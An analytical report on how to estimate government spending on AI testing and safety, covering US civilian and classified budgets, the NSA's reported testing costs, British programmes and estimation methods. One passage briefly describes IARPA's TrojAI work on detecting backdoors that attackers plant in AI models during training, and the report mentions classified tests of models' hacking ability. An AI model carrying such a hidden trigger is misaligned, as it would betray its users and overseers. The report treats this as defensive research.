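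A hypothetical programme costs $100 million in its first year, and 30 percent of that is for AI. Two years later it costs $60 million, and 60 percent is for AI. Spending on AI has risen from $30 million to $36 million, but a count that treats the programme's whole cost as AI spending shows a fall of 40 percent.

The same programme can also appear in more than one count. Deltek runs similar searches for cloud computing, big data and cybersecurity. If a $100 million programme involves AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity, it could appear in full in three totals, and anyone who added those totals would count it as $300 million.

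### Three attribution rules

If a $100 million programme spends 30 percent of its budget on AI and 12 percent on testing, there are at least three ways to decide how much to count as AI testing.

| Rule | Calculation | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | All of the $100 million | $100 million |
| Proportional share | 30 percent of $100 million | $30 million |
| Added cost of the AI testing | 12 percent of $30 million | $3.6 million |

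All three figures describe the same programme, but the largest is almost 28 times the smallest because each measures something different. The first is the size of programmes that involve AI, the second is spending on AI, and the third is what the programme spends because it tests its AI.

The $3.6 million estimate assumes that testing takes the same share of the AI work as of everything else. AI may well need more testing than ordinary hardware, because it can fail in ways its designers did not expect. If half of the programme's $12 million testing budget went to AI, the figure would be $6 million. It could exceed $12 million only if some testing was recorded under another heading, such as data or computing.

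The other assumption is that the programme would save the full $3.6 million if it stopped testing the AI. It might save less if the test range and its staff would be there anyway to test the engine and the radio. In that case, the AI tests might add only $1 million for extra days and computing time, and the answer under a strict reading of the third rule would be $1 million.

A strict reading, which counts only the costs each programme adds, leaves out the fixed cost of shared facilities. Suppose a test range costs $10 million a year to keep open, and five AI programmes each add $1 million by using it. The government pays $15 million, but the strict reading counts only $5 million. It assigns the other $10 million to no programme, because closing any one of them would not save that money. A proportional rule would assign each programme $3 million and account for the full amount. The same problem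 arises with a shared cluster of chips, which may be the most expensive item in testing a large model.

Proportional shares are also difficult to use because someone has to decide whether "30 percent AI" means 30 percent of the money, the staff time or the software. In a combat vehicle, AI might account for a small part of the purchase price but a large part of the yearly running cost. Programme managers also have reasons to choose a convenient measure, such as one that gives a high percentage when leaders want to see more AI, as the Pentagon's do now.

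The added-cost rule is the best of the three for estimating what governments spend on AI testing, as long as the estimate includes a reasonable share of common facilities. The whole-programme rule is the worst, because its estimate depends mostly on the size of the programme around the AI, but it is the only one outsiders can apply with published figures alone. The other two need a percentage that agencies do not publish, so outsiders have to guess it or find it another way.

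Even $3.6 million may be too high an estimate of spending on AI safety, because some of the tests would check whether the system is fast enough or works in the rain. If a third of the money went to looking for dangerous failures, the programme's safety testing would cost $1.2 million.

### Civilian requests and the research crosscut

Civilian agencies also mix safety work with other spending, usually in smaller amounts. Deltek's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $8.0 million for AI at the Department of Labor. The money is for infrastructure, licences, teaching staff about AI, and meeting risk standards in high-impact uses of AI. The last of these is close to safety work. Nothing in the request supports splitting the sum equally among the four, which would give $2 million to meeting risk standards.

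The Environmental Protection Agency's request for $202 million is broader still, covering AI for writing rules, issuing permits and sorting public comments, along with "other programmatic needs". The agency will presumably test these tools before relying on them, since a model that misreads comments could distort a regulation. Deltek gives no separate amount for this testing.

A crosscut is a table that gathers spending on one subject from many agencies' budgets. The United States has one for computing research. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme coordinates this research across the government and publishes a supplement to the president's budget. Participating agencies sort their research spending under subject headings, including AI. This is more useful than a keyword search because the agencies know more about their projects than an outsider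 does.

But the crosscut covers only unclassified research, so it leaves out secret programmes and most of what agencies spend on buying and running AI. It would normally include a university grant to develop a new way of testing models, but not GSA's tests of chatbots that it plans to offer other agencies, because GSA is running a service, not doing research.

The table does not isolate safety either, because research on making models more capable and research on making them less dangerous both count as AI research. The White House budget office's research priorities for fiscal 2027, as quoted by Deltek, also group the two, listing better AI architectures and high-performance techniques along with security against attack and the "interpretability, controllability and steerability" of AI systems. If an agency gave a laboratory $10 million to build a model that was both faster and easier to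 control, it would be following the instructions correctly if it reported the whole $10 million as AI research, and the table would not show how much of the grant paid for the controls.

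## How much AI evaluation is paid for from classified budgets?

Nobody outside the US government knows how much AI evaluation its classified budgets pay for. The only public estimate so far seems to come from the Washington Sun, which reported on September 24, 2026 that the National Security Agency was spending "billions" that year on testing AI models. The intelligence budget is large enough to cover that. But given computing prices, it is hard to see how tests alone could cost so much, and the figure probably includes computers that the NSA also uses for intelligence work.

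### What the two intelligence totals show

American intelligence agencies draw on two budgets. The National Intelligence Program serves policymakers, and the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* lists the NSA and the CIA among the agencies the national program covers.

| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
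|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $30.9 billion | $109.0 billion |
| 2027 (requested) | $81.9 billion | $50 billion | $131.9 billion |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*, which lists both totals over many years. The 2026 figures are what Congress appropriated, $6.5 billion less than the agencies requested.

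By law, the president must disclose the total requested for the National Intelligence Program, but the Director of National Intelligence does not have to disclose anything else about the request, according to the Congressional Research Service. *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the director's office (ODNI), gives the total and rules out any further disclosure of classified figures. The Pentagon took the same position when it published the military total in October, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Pentagon had decided that releasing the total would not endanger any classified activity and that all other figures would stay secret.

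Changes in the totals are no more informative. The national program grew by $4.8 billion in fiscal 2026. A new $2 billion testing program could account for about two-fifths of that growth, but the NSA could instead have paid for the tests by cutting older work, without adding to the total. The military program's request for fiscal 2027 is $19.1 billion, or 62 percent, above what Congress appropriated for 2026. That increase could include billions of dollars for AI testing or none.

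Some classified work may fall outside both totals. According to a note to ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, departments may carry out intelligence-related activities for their own missions, and the table does not include these. If the Treasury paid its own cleared staff to study how an AI model might attack banks, the cost could be counted in the Treasury's budget instead.

Congress gets more detail than the public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*, which accompanied the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026, has a classified annex. If the NSA has a separate budget for testing AI models, the amount would probably be in a document like that.

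### Money that passes through the Air Force

Part of the secret budget is in the Air Force's accounts. The Department of the Air Force requested $391.1 billion for fiscal 2027, but $52.3 billion of that would go to other agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*. The Air Force never handles this "pass-through" money, which has supported secret intelligence programmes for more than six decades. The amount would rise from $45.2 billion, but its share of the department's budget would fall from 17.5 percent in fiscal 2025 to 13.4 percent in 2027 because the rest of the budget is growing faster.

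The magazine's publisher, the Air & Space Forces Association, has an interest in the subject. It argues that the pass-through makes the Air Force look richer than it is and has cost the service money for aircraft. This interest doesn't cast much doubt on the amount, which Air Force officials themselves presented.

Adding the $52.3 billion to the intelligence totals would probably count much of it twice, because Congress appropriates it to the Air Force and ODNI also counts it in the national program. Observers have long assumed that a large part goes to the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency. If so, the money may be largely unrelated to the NSA's tests.

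The Air Force also reports its own classified spending, which may largely overlap with the pass-through, so adding the two would again risk counting money twice. Its classified spending was $45.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $48.0 billion in 2026, within $300 million of the pass-through in both years. The gap is wider in the 2027 request, with $57.0 billion in classified spending and $52.3 billion in the pass-through. The Space Force would have another $17.3 billion in classified spending, up from $6.6 billion.

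None of these figures has a published breakdown by subject. They show that the Pentagon's budget could include a very large testing programme, but not that it does.

### DARPA publishes amounts and IARPA does not

How much the public can learn about a project's funding depends heavily on where the government puts it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, publishes a yearly budget book that lists amounts for individual programmes and describes each programme's past and planned work. A reader can use it to track the funding of a project on making AI harder to deceive from year to year. The book gives much less information about DARPA's classified projects.

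The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of ODNI, does similar work for the intelligence agencies. Its money comes from the national program, so its amounts are not shown separately within the $78.1 billion. Its research is still often quite open. For example, IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for ways to detect hidden backdoors in AI models, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later. IARPA published the programme's aims, and NIST tested the detection methods and posted results.

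An outsider can list much of IARPA's AI safety research but can't add up what it cost. Suppose DARPA ended a $20 million project on AI security and IARPA took over the same researchers and work. Published federal spending on AI safety would fall by $20 million, even though the government was still paying for the work.

### How the NSA came to test commercial models

Before 2026, the NSA was preparing to test AI models. It announced its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect AI systems that matter to national security. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told the agency to use the center to develop the ability to quickly run classified tests of whether models could carry out or worsen cyberattacks.

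The executive order of June 2, 2026 expanded this work. It instructed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability, as quoted in the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA as taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme that followed.

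There are practical reasons to keep such tests secret. A good hacking test might use a software flaw that the NSA knows about and the software's maker does not. Publishing the test would reveal the flaw to attackers and let developers train their models on the answers, after which a high score would mean little. Testers also need security clearances to work with secret material. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill to make NSA reviews mandatory, argues that private testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace the government, according to MeriTalk.

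These are good reasons to hide the test questions and some of the results, but weaker reasons to hide the cost, because an attacker would learn very little from a yearly total about which flaws the NSA had used.

Meanwhile, the public testing centre has become less open. Senator Budd's letter cites reports that officials directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models. By November it had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The public can still see CAISI's budget but no longer its findings, and can see neither for the NSA.

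There is no sign that the government paid for the NSA's new work by taking money from CAISI, whose funding was already flat. A classified test can be paid for from an unclassified budget. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, a civilian agency, in fiscal 2027. If CISA staff help design secret tests, their salaries could well be in that published total, mixed with the cost of protecting water systems and hospitals.

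The programme's scope also affects its cost. ExecutiveGov reports that the White House has told developers it will exclude open-weight models, which are free to download. This reduces the number of early tests, though the NSA could still download and test these models without permission. Gottheimer's bill would raise costs because it would require a new review after any substantial modification and let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. To meet the deadlines, the NSA would need enough staff and machines to review several models at once.

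### The report of "billions"

Two unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that computing was the largest cost. The government has published no total, and the Pentagon declined to discuss the matter.

Officials seem not to have confirmed or denied the story by the end of November, and no later figure seems to have appeared. The Pentagon's silence is poor evidence of whether the story was right, because the department refuses to discuss nearly every number in the intelligence budget and would probably have said nothing either way.

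Several of the story's terms are ambiguous. "Billions" could mean two billion or nine billion. "This year" could mean the calendar year or the fiscal year, which had six days left. "Spending" could refer to payments or to contracts signed. The ambiguity of "testing" matters most, because an agency might also use that word for trying out a new model on its own intelligence work.

Two sources support a figure better than one if they learned it independently, but the second adds little if both heard it at the same briefing. Either source might also have seen a budget heading such as "AI test and evaluation infrastructure" and assumed the whole amount was for tests.

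### Could the NSA afford it?

The claim of "billions" is easy to believe when compared with the size of the budgets. Two billion dollars, the lowest natural reading, is about 2.6 percent of the national program for fiscal 2026 and 1.8 percent of the two programs together.

The NSA's own budget is a stricter test, but its current size is secret. The last detailed public figures are from 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of a budget leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The NSA requested about $10.8 billion, roughly a fifth of the national program. If the agency still had that share, it would have received about $16 billion in fiscal 2026.

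| NSA spending on testing | Share of the national program | Share of a $16 billion NSA budget |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| $5 billion | 6.4% | 31% |
| $9 billion | 11.5% | 56% |

Spending an eighth of the NSA's budget on testing AI would be remarkable but possible. Spending a third or more would be very hard to reconcile with the agency's other work, which includes intercepting foreign communications and protecting the government's most sensitive networks. The last column is only a rough guide, because the NSA's share may have changed a good deal since 2013 and the agency may also receive money from the military program. Still, it suggests that "billions" is more likely to mean two or three than eight or nine.

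The timing makes the claim harder to accept. The government disclosed its intelligence request for fiscal 2026 on June 4, 2025, almost exactly a year before the executive order. The request could have included money for testing, since the NSA already had the task, but it could not have reflected the order's details. Congress then gave the national program $3.8 billion less than requested. To spend $2 billion on testing, the NSA would have needed to plan for it well in advance, receive extra money from Congress, or move a lot of money from other programs during the year.

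The testing programme was also still taking shape shortly before the story appeared. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that talks with developers were under way. He did not say whether the early-access arrangement was fully running, and he would not confirm that any company had given the NSA an unreleased model. If the agency had spent $2 billion entirely in the 114 days between the order and the Sun's story, it would have spent $17.5 million a day. Routine testing could not explain that rate, at least for a programme still negotiating with its participants, though large early purchases could.

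### What would $2 billion of computing buy?

The sources named computing as the largest cost, so the price of chips is another check. At an assumed $3 an hour, renting one advanced AI chip for a year costs $26,280, and $2 billion would rent about 76,000 of them for that long. Actual prices depend on the type of chip and the length of the contract, and a secure facility for classified work would probably cost more than an ordinary data centre.

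| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chips that $2 billion rents for a year |
|---|---|
| $2 | 114,000 |
| $3 | 76,000 |
| $6 | 38,000 |
| $10 | 23,000 |

Computing could be the largest expense without being the only one. If it made up half of the $2 billion, the NSA could rent 38,000 chips continuously for a year at $3 an hour each, which is still a very large number for testing.

Suppose the NSA has 500 hacking tasks and has a model try each one 20 times, since a model that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. Each of the 10,000 attempts lasts ten hours and occupies eight chips, so the full test takes 800,000 chip-hours and costs $2.4 million. This estimate is generous, because a set of eight chips can usually handle many attempts at once. Testing 20 models in a year would cost $48 million, and the NSA would have to do about 42 times as much testing to spend $2 billion.

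Some tests need far more computing power. Testers may retrain a model to see what a determined attacker could get out of it, and retraining a large model takes many chips. They may also run thousands of copies together against a simulated network, or repeat every test whenever a developer changes the model. If all this made each evaluation ten times as expensive, the yearly cost would be $480 million, less than a quarter of the $2 billion that "billions" implies at minimum.

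The 30-day limit on early access gives a similar result. Dividing $2 billion among 20 models leaves $100 million for each. Spending that much on computing within 30 days would take about 46,000 chips per model, running day and night. A company might use that many chips to train a model or serve millions of customers, but it is hard to think of a hacking test that would need them.

The calculation changes if the NSA bought the machines. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including a share of the building and power supply, $2 billion would buy 40,000 chips. The agency could record the whole cost in one year and use the chips for five, for an average of $400 million a year. A multi-year contract with a cloud company would have the same effect if the sources counted its full value in the year the NSA signed it. The agency has signed contracts on this scale before, including a 2022 cloud computing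 deal with Amazon, code-named WildandStormy, worth up to $10 billion.

So the sources could be right that the NSA committed billions to computers on which it tests AI, even if the tests themselves cost far less.

### Computers that also do intelligence work

The NSA has many other uses for such computers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, even though senior Pentagon officials had called the company a "supply chain risk". *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks.

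White House policy also encourages the agencies to combine testing with use. A national security directive issued the same month as the executive order requires them to get the most capable models to their staff quickly. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an instruction to ODNI and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies. An NSA team that receives a new model might spend a week measuring how well it can hack, then let analysts use it on the same machines.

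Who pays for the computing depends on how the NSA gets access to a model. ExecutiveGov mentions a service hosted by the company and a copy of the model inside a government facility. The developer owns the chips for a hosted service and may charge for their use or provide them free, while the government has to supply the chips for its own copy. A government copy is safer for secret tests because the company cannot see what the NSA asks the model to do, but it requires expensive hardware that will sit idle between tests unless the agency finds another use for it.

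Suppose the NSA spends $2 billion on a cluster so that it can test any new model within 30 days. Four models arrive during the year, one at a time, and each occupies the cluster for 30 days. Testing takes up 120 days, or about a third of the year, and analysts use the machines for the other 245. Testing cost about $660 million if the price is divided by machine time, or the full $2 billion if it is assigned to the reason for the purchase. If the NSA had planned to buy the cluster for its analysts anyway, testing added little beyond staff and electricity, although the analysts had to wait for the machines.

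Someone at the NSA could honestly describe this as spending $2 billion on testing. But much of the money paid for ordinary intelligence work, so an outsider who compared that figure with CAISI's budget would greatly overestimate the NSA's testing effort.

The National Reconnaissance Office's test cluster raises the same problem. The office uses AI models to direct satellites and combine their data, according to Defense Daily. Some experiments may test for dangerous failures, while others may only compare models to find which does the job best.

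For these reasons, the Sun's figure is best read as a possible total for computing and other costs connected with testing, and it should not go into a national estimate of AI safety spending at face value. A figure in the tens or hundreds of millions for hacking tests alone would fit the computing prices better, but that range is based on invented workloads, and someone who knew what the NSA runs might put it much higher or lower.

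### Why the $9 billion chip request is not safety spending

The classified request for $9 billion of AI chips, which the New York Times reported, is separate from the Sun's story, though both involve secret money, intelligence agencies and computing on a vast scale. The request covers the intelligence agencies generally, and its main purpose is to let them run the newest models on classified networks. They could also use the chips for testing. The government reportedly moved $800 million sooner to meet the need.

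The $9 billion is only a request, so it does not belong in a table of actual spending. The $800 million is closer to actual spending, but it is for buying chips sooner, which doesn't change what the chips are for.

The $9 billion would also buy equipment that lasts for years. If the chips stayed useful for five years, they would cost $1.8 billion a year. If testing took a tenth of the machine time, and half of that testing looked for ways the models could cause harm, the safety share would be $90 million a year, or 1 percent of the $9 billion. Nobody has published the real proportions, so this example only shows how far the amount might shrink.

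The chip shortage behind the request also gives some reason to doubt the Sun's figure, since an urgent shortage would be surprising if the NSA already had 76,000 chips for testing. Both accounts could still be true. The NSA might be testing on the developers' machines, where a shortage of classified chips would not matter, or it might have ordered chips that have not arrived. The Sun's sources may also have been describing some of the same purchases as the New York Times, in which case adding the two figures would count that money twice.

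### Britain's shared laboratory

Britain also splits this work between open and secret budgets, but it funds more of the testing openly, through AISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, within the range of the earlier estimates. Some of AISI's work on hacking and weapons depends on help from the security services, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that is Britain's closest equivalent to the NSA.

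The Single Intelligence Account funds GCHQ, MI5 (the domestic intelligence service) and MI6 (the foreign one). Parliament votes one published sum for all three. If GCHQ lends AISI an expert on Russian hackers for a test and keeps paying her salary, the cost of the test is split between AISI's open budget and GCHQ's secret one. AISI's published figure then understates the cost of its testing by an amount outsiders cannot see.

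The Laboratory for AI Security Research shows how the two can mix within a single project. The British government announced it in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million of public money, and invited companies to contribute more. The laboratory studies how AI affects national security, including how attackers might use it and how to protect AI systems. Its partners include GCHQ and its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, as well as AISI, the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

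At about $1.30 to the pound, £8.22 million is $10.7 million, close to what CAISI receives in a year. But the £8.22 million was initial funding for a new laboratory and was not announced as an annual budget. It may also leave out much of what the partners contribute, such as any staff, secret data or computing time from GCHQ.

The laboratory's published aims could cover both protecting AI models, which counts as safety work, and using AI to defend networks, which does not. A British total should therefore list the £8.22 million separately as AI security research, with a note that only part of it may concern harm from AI systems. It should also leave out any of that money from AISI's own budget.

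## How can researchers estimate spending that no budget line states?

The British government announced £8.22 million for its AI security laboratory without saying how much of it would fund work on harm from AI systems. Researchers have to estimate such amounts from other evidence of the spending, and there are four main ways to do it.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
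| Classifying project descriptions | A database with a text and an amount for each project | Money for projects on the subject | Texts that mention the subject misleadingly or not at all |
| Searching contracts and grants | Public records of awards | Money committed to outside suppliers and researchers | Work that is secret or done by government staff |
| Counting staff | Number of staff and full cost per person | Yearly cost of a team | A wrong cost per person |
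| Costing the computing | Size of the test programme and price of chips | Computing cost of the tests | Guesses about the workload, which multiply |

The first two are of little use for classified programmes, because the descriptions and contracts are usually secret too.

### Classifying project descriptions

A researcher starts with a database of funded projects, defines the subject, and turns the definition into a rule. The rule can be a list of keywords or a set of instructions for a language model. The researcher then applies the rule to every project description and adds up the funding for the projects that match.

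The largest attempt to estimate such spending for AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose Fundstat initiative analyses government-funded research project by project. For *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (2021), Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues searched 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union. They counted a project if it helped to develop AI tools or used existing ones to contribute something new to another field, such as medicine.

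The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* counted a project as AI if its abstract contained one "core" term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also refer to cells in a brain. To build the list of terms, the team combined two existing lists and searched AI journals for terms with similar uses. The search relied on software that represents each word as a string of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The team then removed the vaguest terms and repeated the search in the funding databases.

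The total rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of that growth came from databases that did not cover the early years. Among databases with a long common record, the total rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, accounted for more than three-quarters of the money counted over the period, so a change in how their applicants write abstracts could noticeably shift the total.

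The OECD's summary gives no error rates for the classification. Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports the OECD's warning that its estimate may not accurately reflect the funding. The OECD study also doesn't isolate safety. It sorts AI projects into 21 topics under five themes, and the theme closest to safety covers education, training and social impact. A project on protecting image recognition from attack might well be classified under computer vision.

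Later Fundstat papers have covered other subjects. Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring governments’ R&D funding response to COVID-19*, applied automatic classification to pandemic research. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained a model on researchers' own judgements of whether their work served the United Nations' development goals. The same approach could work for AI safety, though researchers might exaggerate their work's relevance to safety to attract funding. No newer Fundstat count of AI seems to have appeared.

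Language models can apply a subtler rule than a keyword list. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal 2025 by their title, abstract and project terms. The model was instructed to select only projects in which AI had a substantive role, excluding ordinary statistics and computing. It selected 9,363, or 15.9 percent. These projects received about $6.3 billion, at an average award of $675,129. Their share of the money was higher than their share of projects, at nearly 18 percent, because their awards were larger on average.

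The 2025 count for one agency was well above the OECD's 2019 total for 13 databases, including the NIH's. AI research certainly grew in those six years, but the two studies also used different rules. To separate the two effects, someone would have to apply both sets of rules to the same year's projects. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report how often the model's selections were right.

A model's first answers to finer questions can change a good deal after review. When the model sorted the AI projects by disease, it put 41.5 percent under "Other". After human review and new rules, the figure was 17.7 percent. Sorting AI projects into safety and non-safety would probably be at least as hard, because the same paragraph can describe both making a model more accurate and making it less dangerous.

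Researchers can also train their own classifier, but they need examples of projects that do not belong as well as ones that do. PARIS21's *Identifying Funding towards Statistics* describes a search for statistical projects in a foreign aid database. The team had confirmed examples of statistical projects but no projects labelled as non-statistical. AI safety presents the same difficulty, since a grant without a safety label may be one that nobody has checked.

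The most detailed attempt to classify AI safety research covers papers rather than spending. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This includes alignment, explainability, bias and testing, but not general improvements in accuracy or the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as crime.

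CSET staff labelled articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple labelling rules, kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time, and used them to train a classifier. The 74 percent threshold applies to the rules, and the classifier could be more or less accurate. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. ETO acknowledges some false matches.

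Applying the 2 percent to the OECD's $3.6 billion gives a rough guess of $72 million in public money for safety research in 2019. This assumes that safety papers used as much public money, on average, as other AI papers. That may not hold, because Google is one of the biggest producers of safety articles and presumably pays for most of them itself. The estimate also covers only research grants, so it leaves out most of what governments spend on running tests.

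### Correcting the total for errors

A search for AI safety projects will pick up some money that does not belong and miss some that does. If researchers can measure both errors, they can correct the total:

**estimate = flagged money × precision ÷ recall**

Precision is the share of the flagged money that went to AI safety. Recall is the share of the database's AI safety money that the search flagged.

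Suppose a search flags $400 million, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Multiplying by precision removes the false matches and leaves $240 million. This is three-quarters of the true amount, so dividing by 0.75 gives $320 million, including $80 million that the search missed.

In practice, researchers know the two rates only roughly. If precision is between 0.5 and 0.7 and recall between 0.6 and 0.9, the estimate runs from about $222 million to $467 million. The low end combines the lowest precision with the highest recall, and the high end does the reverse.

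Researchers have to calculate both rates by amount of money, not number of projects, because a few large projects can dominate a total. Suppose a search flags ten projects. Nine are real safety projects worth $1 million each, and the tenth is a $91 million data centre flagged by mistake. The search is right about 90 percent of the projects but only 9 percent of the money. Counting by money also works for mixed projects, provided the researcher has settled on an attribution rule. If a third of a $3 million grant pays for safety work, $1 million counts as correctly flagged and the other $2 million as an error.

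Precision is fairly easy to measure by reading a sample of the flagged projects, with larger projects given a proportionally greater chance of selection. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missing projects are scattered among everything the search rejected. If the database in the example holds $10 billion, the $80 million the search missed is less than 1 percent of the $9.6 billion it did not flag. A sample of 300 projects drawn the same way from the unflagged money would contain only two or three real safety projects on average.

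The estimate then depends heavily on chance. If the sample contained none of the projects the search missed, which would happen about one time in twelve, the researcher would conclude that the search had missed nothing and put the total at $240 million. If it contained five, the estimate would be $400 million. A sample of several thousand would be much more reliable. A language model can make a sample that large practical by picking out likely candidates for people to read, but the estimate will still leave out any projects the model misses.

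The flagged total needs no correction when precision and recall are equal, because the money in false matches then equals the money the search missed. A bad search can therefore produce an accurate total by luck. Tightening a keyword list usually raises precision and lowers recall, which can make an uncorrected total less accurate even though almost every project in it now belongs.

The formula corrects only for errors within the database. If an intelligence agency's projects were never in it, researchers cannot use a recall of 0.75 to estimate what those projects cost.

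### Searching contract and grant records

Governments publish many of the contracts and grants they award, even when the budget behind them is vague. A researcher can search these records for terms such as "model evaluation" and for companies known to sell AI testing, then read the matches, remove duplicates and add up the amounts.

Researchers need to choose carefully which amount in a contract record to count. A record might show a five-year contract with a maximum value of $50 million, of which the agency has committed $6 million so far. Using the maximum would overstate the commitment by a factor of more than eight. Researchers also have to combine later changes to a contract with the original record and avoid counting a subcontract on top of the main contract that pays for it.

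Researchers who search grant announcements by keyword have to read the matches to identify grants for AI safety. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), which sorts American grant notices by the role AI plays in them, includes NIST research to help emergency workers identify objects at the scene, a transport grant for research on AI in traffic management, and State Department money for AI education in Croatia and Japan. A search for "artificial intelligence" would return all of these, but none is obviously about reducing harm from AI. Announcements also describe what an agency wants to fund, so researchers need another record to find out how much it eventually awards.

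A few large projects can determine the estimate. *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) estimates Hungary's public investment in AI at €4.65 billion, based on public documents and interviews. It found financial data for only half of the 22 goals it examined, and three projects made up 98 percent of the documented money. If that share applies to the full total, everything else came to about €93 million. Reclassifying a tenth of the money for the three large projects as ordinary infrastructure would then reduce the total by around €456 million, nearly five times as much as leaving out all the small projects.

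Once a researcher has removed the false matches, the total is best treated as a minimum because it leaves out tests by government staff, secret contracts, and contracts with descriptions such as "technical support services".

### Counting staff and costing computers

Both of these methods build up a cost from the resources a team needs, so neither requires a spending record.

In the staff method, researchers multiply the number of people by the full yearly cost per person. Staff numbers can come from annual reports, answers to legislators or job advertisements. If people divide their time, researchers count only the part spent on testing, so 40 people at half time count as 20.

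The cost per person is the biggest source of error. Someone who knew only that NIST's AI budget pays for the equivalent of 82 staff, and assumed $200,000 each for pay and benefits, would estimate $16.4 million, less than a third of the real $56 million. Using NIST's average of about $680,000 per person would avoid that error for a similar team, but would greatly overestimate the spending of a small office that only writes guidelines.

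For a secret team, the headcount and the cost per person would both be ranges. Suppose job advertisements and former employees suggest that an agency has 150 to 250 people testing models, at a cost of $250,000 to $700,000 each. The yearly total would be between $37.5 million and $175 million. More information about the cost per person would narrow this range more than a better headcount would.

To estimate computing costs, researchers start instead from the tests an agency runs. They multiply the number of models by the tasks per model, the attempts per task, the chip-hours per attempt and the price of a chip-hour. The check on the NSA's reported "billions" used this method for a very large programme. For a small one, suppose a public institute tests 12 models on 300 tasks, with ten attempts at each. If every attempt takes four chips for two hours, the programme needs 288,000 chip-hours,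 which cost $864,000 at $3 each.

Errors grow quickly because the estimate multiplies its inputs. Suppose the number of attempts, the length of each attempt and the number of chips could each be half or double the assumed value. The cost would be $108,000 if all three were half and $6.9 million if all three were double. The three inputs are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low unless their errors have a common cause. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined factor is 2 to the power of √3, or about 3.3. This gives a more reasonable range of $260,000 to $2.9 million.

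This method estimates what the tests should cost, but the agency may pay much more if its machines sit idle between tests. It also leaves out the cost of the people who design the tests. Adding the staff estimate would cover them, but a cost per person based on a team's whole budget, such as NIST's $680,000, already includes some computing, so the total would count that computing twice.

### China

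Spending is harder to estimate for China than for the United States because even China's ordinary budget contains large unexplained amounts. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a CSET study, is the best-known attempt to estimate China's public spending on AI research, and it covers 2018.

Researchers began with the Chinese finance ministry's figure for science and technology spending, 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion). The ministry did not show how much went to AI, so they looked for programmes with more detailed records and assumed that the rest of the spending was similar.

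One estimate of AI's share of Chinese basic research spending was based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found 1,268 AI grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money in the database. In the foundation's own figures for its main programme, AI accounted for 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. The final estimate was 1 to 3 percent.

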